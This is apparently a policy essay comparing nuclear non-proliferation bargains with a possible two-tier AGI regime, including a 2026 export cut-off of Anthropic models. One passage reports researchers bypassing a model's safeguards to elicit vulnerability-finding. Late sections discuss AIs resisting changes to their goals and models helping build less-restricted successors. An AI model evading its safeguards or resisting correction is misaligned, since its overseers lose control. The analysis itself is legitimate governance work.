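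Tannenwald replies that many of the complaints come from states that have no interest in a bomb. She also finds that states that support the treaty have refused stricter inspections because these would fall mainly on states without nuclear weapons. She admits that security and commercial interests may explain some of these refusals. Her evidence suggests that unfairness makes a two-tier regime harder to strengthen, but not that it makes states leave.

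Most non-nuclear states gain something from the treaty even if the five nuclear-weapon states never disarm, because their neighbours abstain too. Brazil and Argentina, for instance, gain more from not having to fear each other's bombs than either would gain from having one. To use invented figures, say a bomb adds 5 to its owner's security and each neighbour's bomb takes away 3. If a state and its four neighbours all build bombs, each ends up with 5 − 12 = −7, compared with 0 if none of them does. But a state that built a bomb in secret while its neighbours abstained would get 5, so the bargain needs inspectors.

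The treaty's defenders also cite its results. In 1963, President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them today: the five that the treaty recognizes as nuclear-weapon states, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. South Africa built six bombs, dismantled them and then joined the treaty. Of the about 190 states that have joined, only North Korea later acquired its first nuclear weapon.

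The treaty is only part of the reason so few states have nuclear weapons. The United States protected Japan and West Germany, and it pressed South Korea and Taiwan to abandon secret programmes. Bombs are also expensive, and many governments never wanted one. *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, a 2014 study by Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow, found that states that had ratified the treaty were not significantly less likely to pursue nuclear weapons after controlling for other factors. Brown and Kaplow caution that this result may be misleading because states choose whether to join, and their test can't separate the treaty's effect from the reasons for joining.

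### Did peaceful assistance spread the bomb?

The idea of sharing nuclear technology for civilian use predates the treaty. President Eisenhower proposed it in 1953 in a programme called Atoms for Peace. An AGI project that gave outsiders chips or models would face the same difficulty he did, since the help might bring recipients closer to building what they had promised not to build.

Countries signed more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements between 1950 and 2000. Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, used statistics on these agreements to test whether civilian aid contributes to the spread of nuclear weapons. He found that states that received aid were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons and to acquire them. This held even for aid that seems harmless, such as training scientists or supplying research reactors. In his view, no form of nuclear assistance is proliferation-proof.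 In *Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2010), several scholars disputed his findings.

Brown and Kaplow studied the IAEA's own aid programme instead. For each country and year between 1972 and 2000, they recorded whether the country had a weapons programme and how many of its aid projects concerned the nuclear fuel cycle, such as finding and processing uranium or running reactors. They controlled for other influences, including military disputes, nuclear rivals, economic capacity and general interest in nuclear technology.

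An average country had 0.7 fuel-cycle projects at a time and a 0.14% chance of having a weapons programme in a given year. With 4.1 projects, the chance was about five times as high but still very low, at 0.75%. For a country like Iran in 2000, a similar increase in projects raised the chance by 12 percentage points. With the agency's aid accounted for, agreements between individual countries no longer had a significant effect, which weakens Fuhrmann's result for those years.

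The numbers don't prove that aid causes weapons programmes. A government that already wants a bomb has good reason to ask for help with uranium, and Brown and Kaplow think the influence probably runs both ways. In either case, the aid can help a weapons programme. A former inspector told them that all the uranium in Pakistan's programme came from sources developed with the agency's aid.

*Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller 2017) finds that states that had or were building nuclear power stations were not significantly more likely to seek nuclear weapons. Among states that did seek them, those with power programmes were not significantly more likely to succeed. Miller suggests that a power programme makes a bomb technically easier to build but politically harder, because it attracts foreign intelligence agencies and inspectors, and because a country that depends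 on imported fuel has more to lose from sanctions. He adds that governments put these restraints in place because they feared that nuclear power would spread the bomb, so their fear may have helped to prevent proliferation.

Hymans (2011) goes further and argues that peaceful aid can hamper a developing country's ability to build a bomb. One of his cases is Yugoslavia, which received foreign help, sought a bomb and never built one.

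These studies measure different things, so they can all be partly right. It may be safe to share inspected reactors but not to help with uranium. Less than 6% of the agency's aid in 2010, about $6.6 million, went to the fuel cycle, and much more went to medicine, farming and nuclear safety. Similarly, sharing a system that reads X-rays would be much less risky for an AGI project than sharing training methods or unmonitored chips. But the distinction helps only if someone enforces it. Of 1,565 aid projects that the American government flagged as possible risks between 1998 and 2006, only 3% came with any description beyond a title.

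The aid was also small and could be withdrawn. The agency spent about $114 million on it in 2010, roughly $0.6 million for each non-nuclear party. Commercial sales were worth far more, but *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* (2009), another of Fuhrmann's studies, found little evidence that suppliers chose their customers to promote non-proliferation. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Technical Cooperation* describes how Cuba, Indonesia and others protested when the agency's board cancelled or suspended projects in Iran, accusing it of using aid as a political tool. Western diplomats answered that the board could not pay for work that might lead to a bomb. Both complaints can be true, and an AGI project would face them too.

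### Is AGI enough like the bomb?

Several proposals for governing AI borrow from the nuclear regime. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Sam Altman of OpenAI have cited the IAEA as a model. Stafford and Trager's model and Belfield's proposed chip agreement draw on the NPT.

Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, reject the comparison, arguing that AI has far more uses than nuclear technology, that nobody can control its ingredients as governments control plutonium, and that a second-rate AI is still valuable. They recommend international standards bodies, like the one for civil aviation, rather than an agency that tries to stop AI from spreading. They are writing about AI in general, though, and a regime for AGI alone might have to restrict much less.

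#### Usefulness

A country can live well without nuclear weapons, and even without nuclear power, which supplies less than 10% of the world's energy. A country that abstained from AGI could lose much of its economic growth. The NPT also separates peaceful from military uses and lets its members keep all the peaceful ones, but the same AGI system might both design medicines and plan wars. Uranium enrichment already raises this problem, and the usual solution is for a state to buy fuel from abroad instead of making its own. An AGI project that sold access but kept the model weights would offer the same solution, and would probably meet the same resentment.

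#### Copying and inspection

Horowitz and Kahn exaggerate the difference between the ingredients of nuclear weapons and those of AI. Uranium ore is fairly common, but enriching it is hard and takes machines and skill. The most advanced AI chips have fewer manufacturers than most controlled nuclear goods, so for now they may be easier to restrict. Horowitz and Kahn reply that smugglers have taken many advanced chips into China and that Chinese companies will eventually learn to make their own.

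Someone who steals an AGI's weights can make a thousand copies of them, which a thief can't do with a warhead. Limits on ingredients also stay effective longer for nuclear weapons. IAEA inspectors have assumed for decades that a bomb takes about 8 kilograms of plutonium, whereas a limit on AI training weakens every year as methods improve.

Inspections for AGI would need to be more reliable, too, because a state could gain much more by cheating. In the earlier example, a secret bomb was worth 5. If a state loses 20 when it is caught, inspectors deter cheating once they have a better than 20% chance of detecting it. If a secret AGI is worth 100, the chance has to exceed 83%. Sanctions could be harsher, but a state that succeeded in building AGI might no longer fear them.

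#### The cut-off date

The NPT recognized five nuclear-weapon states, all of which already had the bomb. The cutoff date had passed by the time governments agreed on the text, so no state could rush to meet it. Nobody has yet built a system that experts generally accept as AGI, so an AGI treaty could not base membership on already having the technology. It would have to reserve AGI for states that hoped to build it first, or for those that had trained a model above a certain size. Such a rule would freeze the lead that the United States and China have in 2026, and if negotiators announced a cutoff date in advance, other states might hurry to qualify.

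A two-tier treaty is harder to defend for AGI than for nuclear weapons. In 1968, the five states that had nuclear weapons would not have disarmed, so the realistic choice was between five nuclear states and many more. No one has AGI yet, so a universal ban would not require anyone to give one up, though American and Chinese companies would have to give up their plans to build one.

#### What would count as disarmament

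If an AGI project promised that its privileges were temporary, someone would have to define how they would end. Under the NPT, the nuclear-weapon states were to give up their weapons. A government that dismantles a warhead loses almost nothing of civilian value, but deleting an AGI that hospitals and factories relied on would hurt everyone, including the excluded states.

A better equivalent would be a promise by the project to share control. It could admit new members, give outsiders votes on safety, or eventually let other states run the system themselves. The record of Article VI suggests that the promise should set dates and name an institution to check progress, and that outsiders should get some of what they are owed before they give up their own options. A state that joins late might be careless or hostile, so a reasonable treaty could also set conditions for joining, but a state would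 have to be able to meet them without the founders' goodwill.

#### Independence

Nuclear weapons can deter an invasion but are of little use for governing other people. The United States lost in Vietnam and the Soviet Union withdrew from Afghanistan, although neither opponent had a bomb. States that joined the NPT therefore kept most of their independence, and many kept the ability to build a bomb if they changed their minds. Japan has a large stock of plutonium and could probably build one within a year or so of leaving the treaty, which gives its allies a reason to take its security seriously.

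MacAskill and Hadshar think superintelligence might let its owner dominate other countries without a war. If so, a right to leave an AGI treaty, like the one in Article X of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, would be of little use, because a state that left could not catch up.

Horowitz and Kahn think that AI's value grows gradually, so a country with a slightly worse system is only slightly worse off. If so, exclusion from the best AI would be unpleasant but bearable, and there would be less reason to impose it. But they concede that superintelligence could give whoever built it a lasting advantage. In that case, AI would be more comparable to nuclear weapons, and excluded states would have stronger grounds for rejecting a treaty modelled on the NPT.

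#### India's lesson for AI

Some Indian commentators have applied their country's nuclear history to AI. In a June 2026 article in The New Indian Express, the researchers Rohit Saxena and Nidhi Singh recall Jaswant Singh's phrase and argue that the people who call most loudly for restraint "are the ones who built without it". They mainly criticize Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who had proposed mandatory testing of frontier AI and a coalition of democracies to manage its supply chain. They object that the American government would then decide which systems the rest of the world could use. They overstate the control it already has by describing an American rule that capped chip exports as still in force, though Washington withdrew it in May 2025.

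Saxena and Nidhi Singh note that India endured decades of technology denial, built its capability anyway and won the 2008 waiver. They want India to make AI systems for farming, health care and government that other countries come to need, so that it can negotiate from strength. They don't conclude that it should reject global rules or build everything itself.

This is sensible advice for a country with India's market and engineers, and it fits the history of the waiver, which depended on India's usefulness as well as its bomb. It would not help a country without those advantages, such as Chad. It may also be too slow even for India, which waited 34 years between its first nuclear test and its acceptance as a nuclear trading partner. An AGI project might make India's systems replaceable much sooner.

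## Whether promises to excluded states would be kept

India won its nuclear waiver because the United States wanted it as a partner and suppliers wanted to sell to it. A state that has agreed not to build AGI may have nothing that a successful project needs, in which case it would have to rely on the project's promises.

### Why a sincere promise can fail

The problem is that the excluded state abstains before the project builds AGI, while the largest payments fall due only afterward. If the project then refuses to pay, the state has nothing left to withhold, because it is too far behind to start competing.

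Promises to excluded states face what political scientists call a commitment problem, which can arise even if nobody lies. A president might intend to share the profits of AGI with Brazil, but Brazil has to decide whether to abstain from developing AGI years before it learns what a later president will do.

A state will demand a larger promise in return for abstaining if it doubts that the project will keep its word. The near-frontier state in the earlier example needed benefits worth 6. If it sees only an even chance that the project will deliver, it needs a promise of 12. But the project would lose only 10 by competing, not counting the extra danger from a second developer. A project that intended to keep its promise would therefore rather compete than promise 12, so only one that intended to cheat would make the offer. With these figures, no honest bargain is possible unless the state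 thinks the project is at least 60% likely to deliver. At even odds, the rival that required 96 would need a promise of 192, nearly twice what AGI is worth in the example.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. It gives two reasons why such promises weaken as the country making them grows more powerful. A penalty that looks large now could look trivial to a country that AI had made far richer and stronger. A government's aims can also change, because new people take office or the same people become more ambitious once domination is possible. The usual penalties for dishonesty might not help, because American voters may not punish a leader for breaking a promise to foreigners, and other governments can punish only a country that still needs their cooperation.

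Growth also makes some promises easier to keep. A fixed payment of 12 is 12% of the value of an AGI worth 100, but only 0.12% of one worth 10,000. A very rich project might pay that much to avoid a dispute. Growth doesn't make sharing control any easier, because a foreign veto constrains a rich project at least as much as a poor one.

Promises to excluded states are least credible if AGI quickly gives the project overwhelming power. If progress is slower, the project will still need foreign customers, parts and minerals, and it will have the same reasons to keep its promises that governments have today.

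### Washington's three tiers

The United States has already tried sorting countries into groups with different access to AI hardware. In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export*, the rule exempted 18 allies, including Britain, France and Japan, from the limits on chip exports. It capped exports to about 120 other countries and banned exports to adversaries such as China and Russia. According to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, the rule also required licences to export the weights of the most advanced models.

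According to the White House, a country in the middle tier could import about 50,000 advanced chips. Its government could double that cap by signing an agreement to align its technology controls with those of the United States.

The middle tier included 17 of the 27 EU members. Poland objected because it is a NATO ally that hosts American troops. The European Commission said it was concerned about the restrictions on some EU members, and that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States rather than a security risk.

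The Trump administration dropped the AI Diffusion Rule on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) gives two main reasons: the rule would have burdened American companies and harmed relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". Officials stopped enforcing the rule but did not formally repeal it. A year later, the law firm Pillsbury was still advising companies to consider their legal exposure.

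Policy has kept changing since then. In March 2026, the Commerce Department withdrew a draft rule that would have required American approval for AI chip exports worldwide, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). In July, the Bureau of Industry and Security let the government of the United Arab Emirates and certain companies there import AI chips without a licence, although the country had been in the capped tier eighteen months earlier. In the same announcement, the bureau noted that the Emirates had reaffirmed a commitment to invest in American AI infrastructure.

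The US government had never promised chips to the second-tier countries, so it broke no promise to them. But the episode shows how quickly one government can change the terms on which everyone else gets AI hardware. The objections may have helped, since officials cited the damage to foreign relations. But American chipmakers also wanted those countries as customers, and a project that had built AGI might need customers less. The Emirates improved their position partly by offering investment, which Chad could not do.

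### The Fable 5 and Mythos 5 cut-off

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected partners, for defending computer systems. Three days later, the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using either version, wherever they lived.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. and covered even the company's foreign employees. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both affected models for every customer. Its other models stayed available.

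#### The stated grounds

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two legal grounds in the order. The first was the department's power to put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second was the risk that military intelligence agencies in countries such as China and Russia would obtain the models. According to Anthropic, the letter gave no details of the danger.

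The immediate cause was a report that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. The two sides disagree about how serious this was. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a method that unlocked the full cyberattack abilities of the more advanced model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities and that the method exposed nothing unique to Mythos. The Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* reported a different concern, that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos.

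The order also stretched existing law. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, the Commerce Department had told companies that using software remotely was not an export. Mayer Brown found no precedent for a licence requirement that applied to every foreigner in the world on these grounds. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, but Anthropic complied at once. ArentFox Schiff's *As the (Customs and Trade) World Turns* (2026) says many companies may find it too costly to disobey even where the department's authority is unclear. Legal limits on the American government would therefore have given foreign users little protection in the short term.

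#### How allies reacted

Al Carns, a British MP and former armed forces minister, said that British hospitals had been piloting the model when a foreign government switched it off. Bruno Retaillau, a French presidential candidate, warned that a country dependent on others for its technology "can be unplugged overnight". Bracy quotes both men in *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*.

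Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said that nobody had done anything wrong but that Canada would be wrong not to diversify, according to Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models*. Bart Groothuis, a Dutch member of the European Parliament, said that Europe would face "digital colonization" without its own models.

#### Why the order ended

The government let a group of American organizations use Mythos again on 26 June and withdrew the order on 30 June, after 18 days. Fable returned worldwide the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed in return to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on procedures for future models, and report malicious activity. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, reserved the right to restore the restrictions.

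The quick reversal shows that a cut-off need not be permanent, but it is weak evidence that allies can get a cut-off lifted, because the published terms were between the American government and an American company, and American organizations regained access to Mythos first.

Pressure from inside the United States may have mattered more. Anthropic's American customers had lost the models too. The heads of Nvidia and Adobe reportedly lobbied the administration, and nearly 80 security experts and executives asked it to lift the order. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, only foreigners would have lost access, and the administration would have faced less pressure at home. A government-run AGI project could probably check nationality. It might also have no competitor whose models foreigners could use while they were cut off.

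Again, Washington had promised its allies nothing, but the case suggests how a promise of access to AGI would be most likely to fail. Any sensible agreement would let the project suspend access in an emergency, and the project would decide what counted as one. Outsiders would be safer if a suspension lapsed after, say, fourteen days unless an independent panel confirmed the danger.

### Two bargains from 1994

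When the Soviet Union broke up, about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads remained in Ukraine. Ukraine agreed to give them up and to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994, Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect its borders and not to use force or economic coercion against it. The last warheads left in 1996. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in 2022.

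The Budapest Memorandum had no means of enforcement. Its signatories agreed to consult if questions arose, and to go to the Security Council, where Russia has a veto, if anyone attacked or threatened Ukraine with nuclear weapons. American negotiators had insisted on the word "assurances" because "guarantees" might have implied a duty to defend Ukraine. Russia later claimed that it had promised only not to use nuclear weapons.

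Another part of the bargain, agreed separately that January, worked. Russia supplied fuel for Ukraine's nuclear power stations while Ukraine shipped warheads to Russia. Each side could stop if the other did, so neither had to rely on a promise to be kept far in the future.

Forethought's coalition would make a similar promise not to violate the sovereignty of states in good standing. As in Budapest, one of the parties making the promise would be the one best able to break it. But Ukraine was in a different position from a state that abstains from AGI. Ukraine had never controlled the warheads' launch codes, so it is unclear how much protection it gave up. And after Russia broke its promise, Ukraine still had an army, and other countries sent it weapons. A state facing a hostile superintelligence might have no defence, so it would need a stronger promise than Ukraine got.

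The deep-seabed regime included a promise that changed before it had to be kept. The Law of the Sea Convention created an authority that was to have its own mining company, the Enterprise. Private miners had to offer the Enterprise their technology on fair commercial terms if it could not buy the equipment elsewhere, and in some cases they had to offer it to developing countries too.

The United States, Britain and West Germany refused to sign the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which required seabed mining companies to transfer technology to the Enterprise, an international mining body. By late 1993, sixty states had ratified the convention, enough to bring it into force, but almost all were developing countries with little money or mining technology. To bring in the industrial countries, the developing countries accepted an agreement in July 1994 that ended compulsory transfer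 and left the Enterprise to buy technology on the open market or obtain it through joint ventures. Nobody had yet mined the seabed commercially, so the promise of technology transfer ended before it had delivered anything.

Most of the ratifications came from countries that wanted the mining technology, but those that already had it could stay out until the terms suited them. An AGI project would have the same advantage. The comparison is otherwise loose, because the developing countries accepted the new terms and had not given up mining programmes of their own in return for the old ones.

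The duty to share mining proceeds survived in 1994, and industrial countries could more easily accept it because it would cost them nothing until mining began. This suggests that a promise of money may last longer than a promise of technology, though either could be broken. In April 2025, President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for mining the international seabed under American law, which would bypass the International Seabed Authority.

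### Payments, shares and review dates

| Remedy | What it protects | What it can't stop |
|---|---|---|
| Payment in advance | Whatever the state has already received | Refusal to make later payments |
| Shares in the project | A legal claim to profits | A host government freezing the shares |
| Data centres and weights spread among members | Members, from a takeover by one of them | Members acting together against outsiders |
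| Shared shutdown switches | Holders, while the project needs those machines | A project that has secretly built replacements |
| Expiry and review dates | A chance to renegotiate | The stronger side using that chance |
| Respect for sovereignty trained into the AI | States, from attacks that need its help | A new AI without that training |

The simplest remedy is for the project to pay part of the amount up front. In the earlier example, the state thought the project had an even chance of keeping its word, so it needed a promise of 12, which it valued at 6. If it received 3 immediately, a further promise of 6, which it would value at 3, would be enough. The total would fall to 9, which an honest project could afford.

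If the project paid early, the excluded state could break its own promise by taking the money and building AGI anyway. Instalments would limit that risk, as they did with Ukraine's reactor fuel, but they protect the state only while it could still resume its own AGI effort. The project would also have the least money before AGI, when excluded states most need to be paid.

Generous early payments don't prove that a project is trustworthy. Patell and Guest use a simple game to show that an aggressive state will pay the same upfront cost as a restrained one if doing so prevents an attack while it builds power. Excluded states should therefore judge an early payment by the benefits it provides, including whether they would last if the project broke its word. A power station in Kenya would keep running, but a subscription to the project's AI would not.

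Shares give outsiders property instead of a promise, but the project's host country controls the courts and the share register. Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves in 2022. That was in response to an invasion, but any host government could do the same to shares in an AGI project. Shares would be somewhat safer if foreigners held the same class as American pension funds, because the project could not cut foreigners' dividends without also cutting the pension funds' and angering voters, though a government could still single out foreign owners.

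An expiry or review date helps whichever side would lose less by walking away. The trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada had its first mandatory review on 1 July 2026. ArentFox Schiff reports that Mexico and Canada wanted to extend it and the United States declined. Its trade benefits continue until 2036, but it now faces annual reviews, which the firm expects Washington to use to seek better terms. Less than three weeks after the first review, President Trump announced 50% tariffs on many Canadian goods, including some that qualify for preferential treatment under the agreement.

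Forethought's treaty might not come up for replacement until after AGI, when outsiders would have the least to offer. Outsiders would benefit more from reviews before AGI, for instance whenever the project wanted to train a model ten times larger than its last. At that stage, chip suppliers and states that could still compete would have something to withhold.

### Chips and switches in other countries

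Forethought proposes safeguards against an American takeover, such as spreading data centres among members and giving the founders shutdown switches. These would not stop the founders from breaking a promise to India.

Patell and Guest suggest an arrangement that could extend to non-members. The United States could place many of its AI chips in a country over which it has little control and use them remotely. If it broke its commitments, the host could seize or destroy the chips. This is a form of escrow, in which a third party holds something valuable to ensure that a promise is kept.

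A neutral country would be a better host for the project's data centre than a founder such as Britain, which depends on American protection. Hosting could give Brazil or Switzerland leverage over the project without requiring them to join it. But a host could misuse that leverage or let someone steal from the data centre, so the project would want strict inspections. A small state without reliable electricity could not host the data centre.

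The threat might also be too weak. If half of the project's chips were abroad and the project was doubling its computing power every year (a rate chosen for illustration), losing those chips would set it back by about a year. A government close to dominating the world might accept that delay, or it might use its new military power to take the chips back. Patell and Guest answer that the host country could destroy the chips as soon as an attack on another country began, so the attacker would have to hit both countries at once.

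They also say it is difficult to find anything valuable enough to put in escrow, because AI could make both money and machines abundant. In a footnote, they suggest prized historical artifacts, which AI can't make more of. But a government willing to conquer other countries seems unlikely to be deterred by the loss of such artifacts.

A penalty could instead be automatic. Patell and Guest imagine a device that would lock important American weapons, AI systems or financial infrastructure if it detected an American first strike. Their precedent is the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, under which UN sanctions would return if a party reported a serious breach, unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. No permanent member could therefore veto the penalty. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure against Iran in 2025, but nobody has used anything like it against a great power.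 A great power would also have to agree to the device and then leave it connected.

### Building restraint into the AI

Every safeguard described so far depends on outsiders being able to impose a penalty. In Patell and Guest's game, an aggressive state keeps its promise only if the penalty for breaking it is at least as large as the gain the state expects from domination. Overwhelming power makes that gain enormous and outsiders' penalties small. Patell and Guest therefore also consider measures that would make domination difficult or impossible rather than penalize it.

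One way to make promises to excluded states more credible is to write respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents in which developers set out how they want their AI to behave. In the weaker version, the text mainly signals good intentions, and a government could later remove it. In the stronger version, the AI would reliably refuse to help anyone, including the people who run the project, attack another country. If those people had no other AI that would help, this could restrain them even after they had gained overwhelming power.

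Nobody knows how to build an AI that would reliably refuse to help break promises to excluded states. Developers can't yet make a model refuse every request they want it to, and anyone with the weights can easily undo some of its training. Excluded states would also need proof that the project had no secret AI without the restriction. A model that refused to plan an invasion might still do ordinary research that led to a new weapon, or help design a successor that would agree to plan the invasion.

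The project could guard against broken promises by requiring each AI to pass the restriction on to the next. But this could make losing control of the AI more likely, because an AI that resisted changes to its goals would be dangerous if those goals contained a mistake. A future government could also use the same method to make its own rule permanent.

The proposal also protects only part of what excluded states want. An AI that respected sovereignty would refuse to overthrow Chad's government, but it could let the project stop payments to Chad or cut off its access. A developer could try to write the payments into the specification too, though an AI that enforced a treaty against its own operators would hold a great deal of power.

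"Active shields" are weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. They would restrain a project only if they made up most of its arsenal and neither side could cause them to misidentify who had attacked first. Patell and Guest think it would be easier to build weapons that stop working outside a set area, because such a weapon only has to detect its own location. Excluded states would still need a way to check that the project had no other weapons.

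Ordinary law could add some protection. Patell and Guest suggest that Congress require the president to consult it before any first strike and to report covert operations more promptly. Such laws would need careful wording. One earlier bill covered only combat by members of the armed forces that lasted more than a week, so it would not apply to an AI attack that involved no soldiers or ended in an hour. These laws would also give a say only to Congress, not to excluded states such as Kenya.

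### Who would have a reason to protect small states?

*Demonstrating Restraint* argues for restraint on the basis of America's own interest. If China expected to lose its independence, it might attack the United States, so reassuring China would make Americans safer. Chad poses no such threat, so Washington has much less reason to reassure it. Small states would benefit mainly from measures that protect every country. They should therefore press for a specification that covers every state's sovereignty, not just that of the project's members and its main rivals.

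Patell and Guest are more hopeful where adversaries are unsure whether AI can bring overwhelming power or how the United States would use it. In those cases, a modest reassurance may be enough. They add that a promise need last only until others catch up. This helps a state less if it has agreed not to build AGI, because that agreement stops it from catching up. It would need the project's promise to last at least as long as its own.

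No remedy available today would reliably bind a project that had already gained overwhelming power. The best protection for excluded states would be what they had obtained before then, such as money already spent on power stations, chips in their own data centres, and copies of models that nobody can withdraw. Some could also host the project's chips. These measures would only soften the loss if the project later turned against them. A poor country might also have to choose between building these protections and paying for clinics.
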